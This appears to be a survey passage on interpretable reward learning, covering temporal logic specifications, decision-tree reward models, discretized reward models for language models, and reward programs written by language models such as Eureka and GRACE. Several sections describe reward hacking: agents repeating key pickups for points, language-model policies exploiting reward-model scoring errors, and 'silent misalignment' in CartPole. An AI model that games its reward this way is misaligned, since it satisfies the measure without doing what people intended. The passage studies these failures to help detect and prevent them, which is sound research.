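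*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) fixes the number of propositions and the general shape of the region in which each one holds, such as a box. It then learns the exact boundaries along with the formula, from successful demonstrations only. The method assumes that people try to keep some quantity low, such as path length. If a demonstrator takes a detour, something must have been in the way, and the detour probably touches its edge. To apply this idea, the method searches for boundaries and a formula under which the demonstrations come close to meeting the standard mathematical conditions for an optimal path with constraints. Under mild assumptions, it returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations. The reader gets a logical structure and a set of regions, but still has to recognise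 that a certain box is the area around the stove.

Language models can also help people write the formulas. *ReasonSTL* trains a model that uses tools to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic, and *LTLGuard* (2026) combines small language models with symbolic reasoning to produce LTL. Both start from a person's written description, so they only help state rules that someone has already thought of. A method like ALGAE, which has a language model propose features missing from a learned reward, might help find other rules. For example, a language model given the feeding demonstrations could propose "the food is safe for cats" as a proposition. The user would still have to approve it, and someone would have to build a detector for it.

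Well-chosen questions can settle which of the named facts matter. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) is named for this approach. For the dinner table, the robot could lay the spoon before the fork and ask whether that is acceptable. A single yes would remove a clause that 71 demonstrations had left in place. But questions can only distinguish between formulas the learner can write down.

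### Degrees of preference and trade-offs between risks

A formula that is only true or false cannot express degrees of preference, even when it names every relevant fact. The jet's formula lost information about distance in this way. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that "run as fast as possible" cannot be expressed this way, but reply that a different formula can often produce the same behaviour. If a runner risks losing at every moment of a race, "win the race" also makes it run as fast as it can. This works when the environment makes slowness risky, but under the cat's formula, dinner at six is no better than dinner at eight.

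Subramani and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In a deterministic environment, no LTL formula can rank three deterministic policies as good, better and best, because each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't. A *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest step, can rank them this way in some environments, and a reward machine can express everything that a Markov reward can. Chou and colleagues avoid the problem by learning both a formula that specifies what the robot must do and a cost function that ranks the ways of doing it.

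When outcomes are uncertain, an LTL objective ranks policies by the probability that they satisfy the formula, so every violation counts the same. Suppose that policy A always feeds the cat but lets it escape on 1% of evenings, while policy B never lets it escape but fails to feed it on 3%. A ranks higher because it satisfies the formula on 99% of evenings, against 97% for B. An owner who considers an escape ten times as bad as a missed meal would prefer B, since the expected harm per evening is equivalent to 0.1 missed meals under A and 0.03 under B. A reward machine can encode this preference with penalties of 10 and 1, if someone can specify them.

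Temporal logic can in turn express objectives that reward machines cannot. One example is the rule that a door must stay shut forever. A policy with a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door at each step will almost certainly open it some day, so it satisfies the rule with probability zero. Under the formula, it ranks as low as a policy that opens the door at once. A reward machine with a penalty of 1 for the first opening and a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the policy's value by only about 0.01, so the policy scores as nearly perfect. Subramani and colleagues show that with discounted rewards, a tiny change in the policy can only make a tiny difference to its value, so no discounted reward machine can avoid this. Which ranking is better depends on whether the owner literally means that the door must never open.

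| Objective | Markov reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash the bowl before filling it | Only if the state records the washing | Yes | Yes |
| Rank three outcomes as good, better and best | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never open the door, with any chance of opening it equally bad at each step | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the chance of an escape below 1%, with no credit for going lower | No | No | No |

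The last objective fails in all three because each scores whole trajectories and averages the scores. Lowering the chance of an escape from 1% to 0% then improves the average as much as lowering it from 5% to 4%. A neural network that scores trajectories has the same limitation if the agent maximises its average score. Subramani and colleagues avoid this limitation by applying a threshold to the average itself. They also ask whether such objectives are reasonable, since a preference that no average of scores can represent violates one of the standard axioms of rational choice under risk. Yet safety regulations often take this form, setting a maximum permitted risk without rewarding further reductions below it.

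Their comparison favors LTL in one respect, because it counts every possible step from one state to another as a proposition, which lets a formula refer to anything in the state, including chocolate. A formula that a person could read uses only a handful of named propositions, so it can express less. However, many reward learning methods assume a Markov reward from the start, as Christiano and colleagues did for the backflip, so the reward from their networks could not depend on whether the robot had washed the bowl first unless the input included that fact.

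## Decision trees as reward functions

A decision tree can express degrees of preference that a true-or-false formula cannot, because each leaf holds a number. Somebody chose the thresholds in the first section's jet tree by hand. A learning method has to infer thresholds from comparisons that don't include them.

### From preferences to a tree in four steps

Engineers train a neural network by making small changes to its parameters that reduce the error. This doesn't work for a tree, because a small change to a threshold usually alters no predictions. Bewley and colleagues therefore build the tree in four steps, refining a method that Bewley and Lecue (2022) introduced in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*.

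The first step gives every recorded flight a score. If $g_i$ is the score of flight $i$, the method looks for the scores that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\ln\left(1+e^{\,g_i-g_j}\right),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons in which the evaluator preferred flight $j$ to flight $i$. This is the Bradley–Terry penalty applied to whole flights. The method then rescales the scores and shifts them so that they are all positive or all negative. The shift doesn't affect comparisons between flights of equal length, but it matters when a flight can end early. If every step of a landing earned a positive reward, the jet would gain by putting off the landing, so Bewley and colleagues used negative rewards for that task.

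The second step turns these scores into a reward for each leaf. Let $T_i$ be the number of steps in flight $i$, and $n_{il}$ the number of those steps that fall into leaf $l$. The reward of the leaf is

$$r_l=\frac{\sum_i n_{il}\,g_i/T_i}{\sum_i n_{il}}.$$

Suppose flight P has a score of 8 and flight Q a score of 4, and each lasts four steps. The tree has two leaves, "near the target" and "far away". P spends three steps near the target and one far away, and Q does the opposite. Dividing each score equally among the steps gives 2 per step for P and 1 for Q. Each leaf then gets the average value of its steps, which is (2 + 2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 1.75 for the near leaf and 1.25 for the far leaf. With these rewards, P totals 6.5 and Q 5.5. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 4 to 1 because P's far step got as much credit as its near ones. Bewley and colleagues concede that the rule looks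 naive, but it had proved more robust than several more complex alternatives.

The third step grows the tree from a single leaf. The algorithm tries splitting every leaf on every feature, at every threshold halfway between neighbouring recorded values, and keeps the split that leaves the fewest preferences wrongly predicted. It stops when no single split helps or the tree has 100 leaves. The older method chose splits that made the scores within each leaf as similar as possible, as CART does. Both methods are greedy, so they can miss a pair of splits that helps only in combination. Bewley and colleagues list this as something to improve.

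The last step prunes. The algorithm removes one rule after another until only a single leaf is left, and then picks the tree $\mathcal T$ from this sequence that minimises

$$\ell(\mathcal T)+\alpha L_{\mathcal T},\qquad \alpha=0.005,$$

where $\ell$ is the share of preferences the tree gets wrong and $L_{\mathcal T}$ is its number of leaves. A tree with 20 leaves and 8% errors scores 0.18 and beats a tree with 50 leaves and 2% errors, which scores 0.27. With 1,000 preferences, an extra leaf has to correct more than five of them to be worth keeping. The engineer who sets $\alpha$ thus decides how much accuracy to give up for a shorter objective, and Bewley and colleagues settled on 0.005 by informal search.

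### Trees and networks on three flying tasks

Bewley and colleagues compared trees with neural networks on three tasks in their aircraft simulator. In Follow, the jet turns to fly in formation with another jet on a straight course. In Chase, it pursues an erratic jet without dropping below an altitude of 50, and in Land it approaches a runway. A program, not a pilot, judged 1,000 pairs of flights, using the true reward function to pick the one with the higher total reward. After each of 200 flights, the program compared the new flight with some earlier ones, and the learner rebuilt its reward function and planned the next flight to maximise it.

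The researchers repeated every experiment ten times and measured how much reward the jet lost, by the true standard, compared with a jet that planned with the true reward. They divided this by the loss of a jet that flew at random, so 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than chance. The medians were:

| Task | True reward | Neural network | Tree | Tree with the older splitting rule |
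|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Weighted sum of three features | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | Four features and a jump at altitude 50 | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | Many features and four jumps | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative value means the jet did better with the learned reward than with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way. The trees lost little performance and, with around 20 leaves, were small enough to read in full.

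The gap between tree and network was widest on Follow, which has the simplest true reward of the three:

$$r=-(\text{distance}+0.05\times\text{closing speed}+10\times\text{tilt error}).$$

Three weights fully describe a linear reward function of three features, but a decision tree can only approximate it. Each test in the tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the tree divides the feature space into boxes and gives each box a constant reward. It needs ten steps to approximate the slope in one feature to within 5% of the reward's range along that feature. Ten steps in each of the three features make 1,000 boxes.

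Extra data can improve a decision tree slowly when the true reward adds up one smooth curve per feature, as a weighted sum does. In *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove that a large class of tree algorithms learns such functions far less efficiently than the best possible method. Each leaf averages only the data inside it, so what a tree learns about distance at one tilt angle doesn't carry over to another.

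Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, and add that further experiments would have to test this. They used only three tasks, which differ in more than linearity. Chase and Land also contain sloping terms, so a tree could not represent the true reward exactly in any of the three tasks. But part of the true reward in Chase and Land consisted of jumps, which a tree can copy exactly, and this may have helped the trees.

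On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the recorded preferences more accurately than the networks did, but the jets guided by the trees flew worse. The better fit is unsurprising because the growth step minimises this prediction error, but the worse flying confirms that agreement with the data is a poor guide to regret.

The labels contained fewer mistakes than real ones would. When the researchers added mistakes, both the trees and the networks performed well until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Both performed only slightly worse with a quarter of the data. The trees were at least as robust as the networks.

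### Reading the tree for Chase

The best tree for Chase has 17 leaves. It uses all four features of the true reward and has a test at exactly the right altitude, 50, below which the reward is low. Jets that planned with this tree broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights.

The true reward is highest at a distance of 20 from the other jet, but the lowest distance threshold in the tree is 43.3, so its distance tests can't distinguish a jet at 40 from one about to collide. An inspector who knew that the jets should keep apart could see this from the list of thresholds. Bewley and colleagues suspect that too few of the comparisons depended on such short distances, and propose choosing the comparisons more cleverly. The tree also contains features that the true reward lacks, such as a penalty for falling further behind, which may even have helped the jet learn.

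An inspector can also trace each number in the tree back to the answers behind it. The leaf for flying too low contains 30 steps from four flights. In 49 comparisons, one flight had visited this leaf and the other had visited the neighbouring leaf above the limit, and the evaluator always preferred the flight that stayed out of the low leaf. Another leaf gives a high reward for being more than 73 away from the target, which makes no sense. It contains a single step, from the eighth best of the 200 flights, and the second step of the method spread that flight's score over all its steps. An inspector who spots such a leaf can delete it, whereas a similar error in a network would be much harder to find.

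### Trees that train like networks

If a test could compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, ten leaves would be enough for Follow, since all the tests could use the same sum. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* argues against such tests because rules that combine many features are far harder to read. But single-feature tests require features that mean something on their own, unlike the individual pixels of an image.

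Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, therefore use *differentiable decision trees*, in which every test is a weighted sum and every answer is a probability. The probability that an input $x$ goes left at a test with weights $w$ and offset $b$ is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharp the test is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability $P_l(x)$ of reaching leaf $l$. The tree's *soft* output is the average over all leaves, $\sum_l P_l(x)\,r_l$. Small changes to the weights change this output smoothly, so engineers can train the whole tree at once on preferences, as they would a network.

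The *hard* output is the reward of the most probable leaf. Suppose a tree has one test, with a reward of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and $p$ is the probability of going left. As $p$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.4, the soft output falls with it, while the hard output is 1, 1 and 0. A reader can trace the hard output down a single path, whereas the soft output mixes every leaf.

Kalra and Brown also tried two kinds of leaf. With class leaves, the user lists the possible rewards and each leaf learns probabilities for them. With interpolating leaves, the user gives only a minimum and maximum reward, and each leaf learns a value in between.

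### Silent misalignment in CartPole

CartPole is a standard simulated task in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. In Kalra and Brown's version, the true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. They recorded carts moving at random, labelled 2,000 pairs of recordings according to the true reward, and trained a tree with three tests and four leaves. They also trained a small neural network on the same labels. Then they trained policies on each learned reward and scored them by the true one over 200 steps, with ten training runs for each:

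| Starting position | Tree, soft | Tree, hard | Neural network | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the centre, as in the recordings | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 | 200.0 |
| At the edge of the permitted track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 | 172.0 |

Policies trained on the hard tree scored perfectly when the cart started in the centre of the track, but when it started at the edge, they balanced the pole and left the permitted part of the track almost at once. Keeping the pole upright is a good enough stand-in for the true reward as long as the cart starts in the middle. Kalra and Brown call this *silent misalignment*, meaning that a learned objective is wrong but produces good behaviour in the conditions tested. They compare it to a bug that never triggers an error message.

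Kalra and Brown saw the problem in the tree before training a policy on it. The tree takes only two inputs, cart position and pole angle, so they could draw each test as a coloured map. The maps showed that the routing depended mostly on the angle, and none had a boundary near 2.4 or −2.4. They found the neural network's fault only after training a policy and moving the starting point.

This is the clearest demonstration so far of how a readable objective can help, but the conditions were favourable. Kalra and Brown knew that cart position mattered and that the recordings hardly covered it, so they knew which boundary to look for. A reader who didn't know about the track limit would have seen a sensible rule for keeping a pole upright. Anyone can also plot a neural reward model with two inputs as a map, so the case is stronger evidence for inspecting an objective before training on it than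 for requiring the objective to be a tree.

### Were the data or the class to blame?

Kalra and Brown attribute the failure to the data. In random play, the pole usually falls long before the cart leaves the track, so the recordings contain little evidence about position. The neural network's result supports this explanation, since the network could represent the track limit but also failed when the cart started at the edge.

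The tree was also too shallow to represent the true reward, which covers a four-sided box. Reaching any of the tree's four leaves takes two tests, so with hard outputs each leaf covers a region bounded by at most two straight lines. Such a region is a wedge, a strip or a half-plane, and it extends forever in at least one direction. The tree rewards one or more of these regions, so whatever the training data, it would have rewarded some states far outside the box.

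A tree could outline the box with four tests in a row and five leaves. Kalra and Brown's trees are always complete, so one with four tests in a row would need 15 tests and 16 leaves in total. Soft outputs allow more rounded shapes because they mix the leaves, but then nobody can read off the boundary.

The data were therefore enough to cause the failure, but better data alone could not have made the hard tree correct. With better data, it might still have passed the test in the table, because the carts started only at the right-hand edge and a limit on one side could have been enough. Retraining this tree and a deeper one on recordings with carts at both edges would show how much the data and the tree's depth each matter.

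An inspector who notices the missing boundary and collects more comparisons would get another tree with a boundary missing, perhaps a less obvious one. The inspector has to count the tests to see that no tree of this size can be right.

### Handwritten digits and Atari games

To test trees on images, Kalra and Brown built grids in which every cell shows a handwritten digit, and the digit's value is the reward for being there. The smaller grid has 25 cells with digits from 0 to 3, and its tree has three tests. The larger has 100 cells with digits from 0 to 9, and its tree has 15. Policies trained on the learned rewards earned the following shares of the best possible return, averaged over 100 grids:

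| Digits | Class leaves, soft or hard | Interpolating leaves, soft | Interpolating leaves, hard | Neural network | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 71.7% | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% | 7.6% |
| 0 to 9 | 79.6% | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% | 7.9% |

Class leaves did badly even though they had a list of the correct rewards. In the smaller tree, every leaf's most likely value was either 0 or 3, so the tree's hard output could never be 1 or 2.

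Each test in these trees has 784 weights, one per pixel, which nobody can interpret by reading the numbers. Kalra and Brown drew a picture of each test to show which pixels push an image toward the left or right branch. In the small tree, one test separates 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, and the two tests below it separate the digits within each pair. In the tree with 15 tests, some patterns were still visible, but Kalra and Brown found it hard to say exactly how the tree sorted the digits, even though the task is easy for people.

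The Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider were harder still. The input is four consecutive video frames, and each test contains a small convolutional network, a type of network designed for images. Some leaves turned out to be unreachable, so the researchers also trained versions with a penalty that pushes each test to send about half of the inputs each way. The baseline was T-REX, an earlier neural reward model. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, which keeps a few lucky runs from dominating:

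| Game | Soft | Hard | Soft, with penalty | Hard, with penalty | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 12.8 | 16.6 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider | 94.9 | 64.1 | 30.2 | 7.6 | 254.9 |

To find out what a test does, Kalra and Brown sorted game frames by how likely the test was to send them left, then compared the most and least likely frames. In Breakout, the tree rewarded frames with many missing bricks, although the game awards points for hitting a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave a reward of 1 when a shot was about to hit an enemy ship and 0 once the ship was destroyed. This error probably arose because the screen flashes yellow both when a ship is destroyed and when the player loses a life. Policies trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Policies trained on T-REX did the same, but in that case the researchers learned of the problem only from the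 finished policy.

These findings are useful, but the inspector gets them by looking at example frames and guessing what they have in common, as one would with any neural network, rather than by reading a rule. The tree helps by splitting the objective into three small networks that the inspector can examine one at a time.

### Rewards that train well and rewards that read well

Kalra and Brown conclude that their two aims conflict. The best tree on each Atari game used soft outputs, which no one can trace to a few decisions. They suspect that hard outputs give the learner too little guidance, because the reward is constant within each leaf.

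The paper's results only partly support this. On Breakout without the penalty, the hard output scored higher than the soft one, and on CartPole it did at least as well. The Atari results are inconclusive because each setting had only ten runs and scores varied enormously between runs.

How much steps in the reward hurt performance probably also depends on the agent. Bewley and colleagues' trees only have hard outputs, yet jets using them did nearly as well as jets using a network. The jets plan by simulating ten time steps ahead, so they can find a better leaf before they reach it. The Atari agents had no such planner and had to find better leaves by trial and error.

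For language models, a reward that changes in steps can even be an advantage. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) shows that neural reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and a policy can learn to exploit these differences. When a prompt asked for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, though both won a title there that year. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score.

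Suppose that right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and that the reward model is always off by less than 0.5. Every wrong answer scores below 0.5 and every right one above it, so rounding scores to 0 or 1 at that threshold recovers the true reward exactly. Without rounding, a policy that already answers correctly can raise its score from 0.6 to 1.4 by exploiting the model's errors. In practice, nobody knows where to put the threshold. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate the model's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of it, then use that estimate to sort answers into groups, giving all answers in a group the same score. On benchmarks of instruction-following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the original ones, and often much better.

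Steps in the reward therefore seem to help when the intended objective has only a few levels, and to hurt when it changes gradually, as in Follow. Grouping doesn't make the network more readable, but it weakens the argument that a reward must be finely graded to train well.

### Later trees and rule lists

Newer methods keep the hard tree and try to learn it more directly. *DT-PBO* (2025) searches for the option a person likes best by asking them to compare pairs of options. It scores a split by how consistently the winners fall on one side and the losers on the other. If, in ten comparisons, the winner is on the right and the loser on the left seven times, the reverse happens once, and both are on the same side twice, the split scores (7 − 1)/10 = 0.6. Once a split separates a pair, the method ignores that pair when choosing the splits below, which keeps the tree short. Since people compare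 single options instead of whole flights, the method doesn't have to divide a score among many steps.

The comparison method was the Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that is hard to read. Across eight artificial test functions, the trees did better on three with many bumps or ridges and worse on two smooth ones. This fits the pattern in the aircraft tasks. On real people's sushi rankings, the trees correctly predicted 88.8% of new comparisons and the Gaussian process 89.5%.

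*DT-PBO* also includes a test on deciding which of two patients' messages to a clinic is more urgent. A language model proposed features, such as chest pain or wheezing, and extracted them from the messages, and a tree learned to rank the messages using these features. The tree was right on 69.9% of new pairs, compared with 65.0% when the same language model judged the pairs itself. A fine-tuned language model had reached 73% in earlier work by Gatto and colleagues. A doctor can check the tree's rules, but has to trust the language model to extract features such as wheezing correctly.

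Li (2025) built a similar two-layer reward model for chatbots. A network with 27 billion parameters rates each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a tree three tests deep uses the differences between the ratings to predict which answer people would prefer. In January 2025 the model led the RewardBench ranking with 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for the network it started from, so adding the readable layer did not reduce accuracy. But the tree may not reveal much, because its first test compares the helpfulness ratings, and only the network determines what counts as helpful. Trees fitted to the choices of other judges were more informative. The one for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, tested verbosity first, which showed that the model preferred long answers.

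*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) points out that trees over differences assume constant trade-offs, so going from terrible to poor counts as much as going from good to excellent. Such a tree also may not define a reward function. Suppose it picks the more helpful answer if the helpfulness ratings differ by at least two points, and otherwise the more correct one. Answers A, B and C have helpfulness ratings of 4, 3 and 2 and correctness ratings of 2, 3 and 4. The tree then picks B over A, C over B and A over C, and no set of scores can produce that cycle. Trees that score each option separately, like those of Bewley and colleagues and *DT-PBO*, cannot produce cycles.

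To make the weighted tests of differentiable trees easier to read, *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (2026) adds a penalty during training so that a few inputs dominate each test. The paper uses these trees as policies, but the same penalty could apply to trees used as rewards. The penalty would help most where inputs have names, since a test that depends on three pixels is no easier to understand than one that depends on 784.

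A rule list is a set of conditions without a tree's branching. *AutoRule* (2025) learns such a list for language models. A reasoning model explains why people preferred one answer to another, extracts general rules from each explanation and merges the duplicates, which typically leaves 1–2% of the original rules. The reward then depends on which of these rules an answer satisfies. The rules are sentences instead of thresholds, so they can refer to qualities that nobody has quantified.

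## Reward functions written as program code

The five-line reward for the chasing jet had the right structure but too small a penalty for flying low. In early work on learning reward programs, people wrote the code and an algorithm learned only numbers like this one. More recently, language models have written the whole program. (A program can also choose actions directly, but it is then a policy and not an objective.)

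### Programs with holes

Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, call the unfinished program a *sketch*. In DoorKey, one of their three grid worlds, an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A simplified version of the sketch is:

```
reached the goal:                       a
unlocked the door:                      b
closed the door:                        c
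picked up the key:                      d
dropped the key before using it:        e
```

The letters are holes for the learner to fill. If picking up the key earns 2 points and dropping it loses 1, the agent can keep repeating the two actions, gaining a point each time, without ever opening the door. The engineer therefore adds constraints, such as $d+e\le 0$ and a rule that nothing earns more than reaching the goal.

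Many sets of numbers meet these constraints, so the learner uses demonstrations to choose among them. It samples numbers for the holes, trains an agent on the most likely program so far, and trains a neural network to distinguish the agent's trajectories from the expert's. It then shifts the sampling towards programs that make the two sets of trajectories hard to tell apart.

With ten demonstrations, agents learned DoorKey, while two methods that learn neural rewards got almost nothing. One of them, GAIL, also trains a network to tell expert from agent but uses it directly as the reward. The learner needed only one demonstration in two of the three worlds, but in the hardest world results fell sharply with fewer than six. The constraints alone were not enough, since in one world agents trained with random numbers that met them learned more slowly than agents rewarded only for finishing.

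Zhou and Li acknowledge that it may be impossible to fill the holes in a way that reproduces the expert's behaviour. This is approximation error again, and it can happen when the person who wrote the sketch forgot an event that matters.

### Rewards written by a language model

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the entire reward function. Given the simulator's source code and a description of the task, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate programs. The system trained a policy on each candidate and scored the policies with a true measure of success. It then returned the best program to GPT-4 for revision, along with a record of how the value of each reward term had changed during training. After five rounds, the resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

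Eureka needs the true measure of success from the start, so it does not learn what people want. It finds a reward that is easier to learn from than the true measure, which on many of the tasks only recorded success or failure. Most of its rewards correlated weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better. An inspector who rejected every program that differed from their own would have rejected some of the best ones.

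Later methods try to work without the true measure. For agents that learn from recorded data, *PROF* (2025) has a language model write candidate rewards, ranks them by a preference score and refines the best. GRACE goes further by describing the task to the language model only through the demonstrations and any instruction that came with them.

### How GRACE turns demonstrations into code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm et al., 2026) starts with a few expert trajectories and a set of negative ones, usually from an agent acting at random. A language model uses some of the expert trajectories to write a first set of Python functions, each of which takes a state and returns a number. The model can also mark which expert states complete the task, and the other expert states then become negative examples.

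The next step scores every program by its *fitness*:

$$f(r)=\mathbb E_{s\sim S_e}\big[\ln D_r(s)\big]+\mathbb E_{s\sim S_n}\big[\ln(1-D_r(s))\big],\qquad D_r(s)=\frac{e^{r(s)}}{e^{r(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

$S_e$ contains the expert states and $S_n$ the negative states, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. $D_r(s)$ is the probability under program $r$ that state $s$ came from the expert. The maximum fitness is 0. Suppose that $\pi(a\mid s)$ is always 0.5. A program that assigns a reward of 2 to expert states and −2 to negative states then has $D_r$ values of 0.94 and 0.21, and its fitness is about −0.3. A program that assigns 2 to every state has a fitness of about −2.8.

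The search then picks programs to improve, with probabilities proportional to $e^{f(r)}$, so it is about 12 times as likely to pick the first program as the second. The language model receives the chosen program's code, a sample of states that the program misjudged and the rewards it gave them. It then rewrites the code to correct these errors. One early program had the wrong colour code for yellow and didn't recognise boxes, and the model fixed both within ten rounds. The search keeps the fittest programs and repeats. In the robot simulations, the search made about 2,000 calls to the language model per task.

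Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the best program and adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples. If the policy has found a way to score highly without doing the task, the language model receives those trajectories in the next round and can correct the program. This step could have caught the made-up citations in the earlier example. However, it also labels the policy's good states as negative. Sapora and colleagues used this step only in the robot simulations and judged it unnecessary in their other two domains.

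### How well GRACE's rewards train agents

BabyAI is a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". The table shows success rates for some of the 20 tasks, and for one reward that covers many tasks:

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations per task | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
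| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Swap two balls between rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE needed far fewer demonstrations than GAIL, but the two methods differed in more than whether the reward was code or a network. GRACE's programs read a grid that lists the type and colour of every object, whereas the GAIL network worked from images. GRACE could also draw on what the language model had learned about keys, doors and similar games. The agents that outperformed those trained on the true reward probably did so because the true reward is given only at the end, while a learned one can also reward progress.

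The exception is the task of opening the door that matches the key. Sapora and colleagues report that the learned reward ranked all expert states above all negative ones on every BabyAI task, but agents trained on it succeeded at this one only 35% of the time, compared with 79% for the true reward. Either the program described the wrong goal or it gave too little guidance, and we can't tell which from the ranking accuracy. The researchers had invented this task and two others so that the language model could not have seen them in public code. On the other two, even agents trained on the true reward succeeded at most 9% of the time, so we can learn little about the programs from those tasks.

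The robot simulations come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. On Humanoid, which has the most complex body, agents trained on GRACE's rewards averaged returns of 5,809 with GPT-4o and 5,921 with Qwen3-Coder, a smaller open model. Agents trained on the true reward averaged 6,455, and those trained by GAIL with 200 demonstrations averaged 6,521. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language models had trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe a humanoid's state. On three simpler bodies, GRACE was slightly ahead of GAIL, though often by less than the variation between runs.

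They also tested GRACE on the clock app of an Android phone, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and eight each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. The negative examples came from other apps. The learned reward perfectly separated the demonstrations from the negative examples, including on recordings held out from training. This is an easy test, since a recording of the calculator doesn't show what a wrongly set timer looks like. The paper gives the trained agent's success only as a curve averaged over the three tasks.

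### What limits a class of programs

A general programming language can express any rule that a computer can calculate. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) collected games that people had made up and expressed the games' goals as programs. But Python can also express a neural network, with every learned number typed out. Requiring the objective to be a program therefore rules out almost nothing and does not make it readable. Unlike a tree with seven leaves, which is short by definition, a program is only as readable as its author makes it. In practice, the limits on the objective are the program's length, the variables it can use and the kinds of code that the language model writing it tends to produce.

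In Bewley and colleagues' trees, each extra leaf carried a penalty that better predictions had to outweigh. GRACE's fitness formula has no penalty for size, so a program can keep growing as long as each addition corrects an error.

The available variables matter more, as they did for logic formulas. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) observes that reward programs shift the difficulty from predicting rewards to designing features and getting reliable access to the state. Sapora and colleagues note that "navigate to the cat" is hard to program because someone would have to define what a cat looks like in pixels.

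A language model tends to write only a small fraction of the possible programs, which helps it generalize from little data, much as a small hypothesis class does for trees. Suppose that a program consists of 50 symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which allows $100^{50}$ combinations. With 200 comparisons, the earlier formula for finite classes guarantees the error rate only to within 0.76, which is too loose to be useful. If the model would only ever write 2,000 of these programs, whatever the data, the margin falls to 0.17. The calculation doesn't strictly apply to GRACE, because its language model is given the data before it writes. But a similar effect could explain how eight demonstrations can be enough, provided that the right program is among those the model tends to write.

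When the task was to open two doors in order, GRACE often generated a reward function that ignored the order. In the task with two balls, it sometimes generated one that rewarded picking both up and dropping them anywhere. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to notice the error to choose the example.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied these habits in grid worlds, including DoorKey. They found two common faults in programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. Some misread the simulator's interface, and others gave bonuses that piled up without the agent finishing, like the points for picking up and dropping the key. In DoorKey, the success rate depended almost entirely on which program the model wrote. Its standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points between programs written for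 the same task, but only 0.3 points between training runs with the same program.

Wang and colleagues then gave the model a diagnosis of each failure and let it revise its code. Agents succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% without any bonuses. But much of the benefit came from the prompt's list of typical faults. When the model had the same list for its first attempt, revising gave no significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks.

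### Reading two of GRACE's programs

Sapora and colleagues describe their rewards as transparent and verifiable, and they print two of them in full. The reward for setting a timer is about 220 lines long, but its functions have sensible names and a programmer can follow it. It gives 0.2 for being on the timer tab, up to 0.7 more as the digits match the requested time, and 100 for an exact match. An attempt lasts 20 steps, so an agent that stalls just before finishing gets less than 20 in total, well below the 100 for finishing. According to a comment in the code, the right digits count as success even before the timer starts, which is correct only if "set a timer" doesn't include starting it.

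Another problem, which is harder to spot, is in how the program reads the time on the screen. The program first looks for a number of minutes followed by a number of seconds, and if it finds them, it sets the hours to zero. If the screen shows "1 hour 5 minutes 0 seconds", the program reads five minutes. An agent asked for a five-minute timer would then get the full reward for one that rings an hour late. To catch this, a reader would have to notice the flaw in a single search pattern and know whether the clock app ever writes the time that way, which can't be learned from the code.

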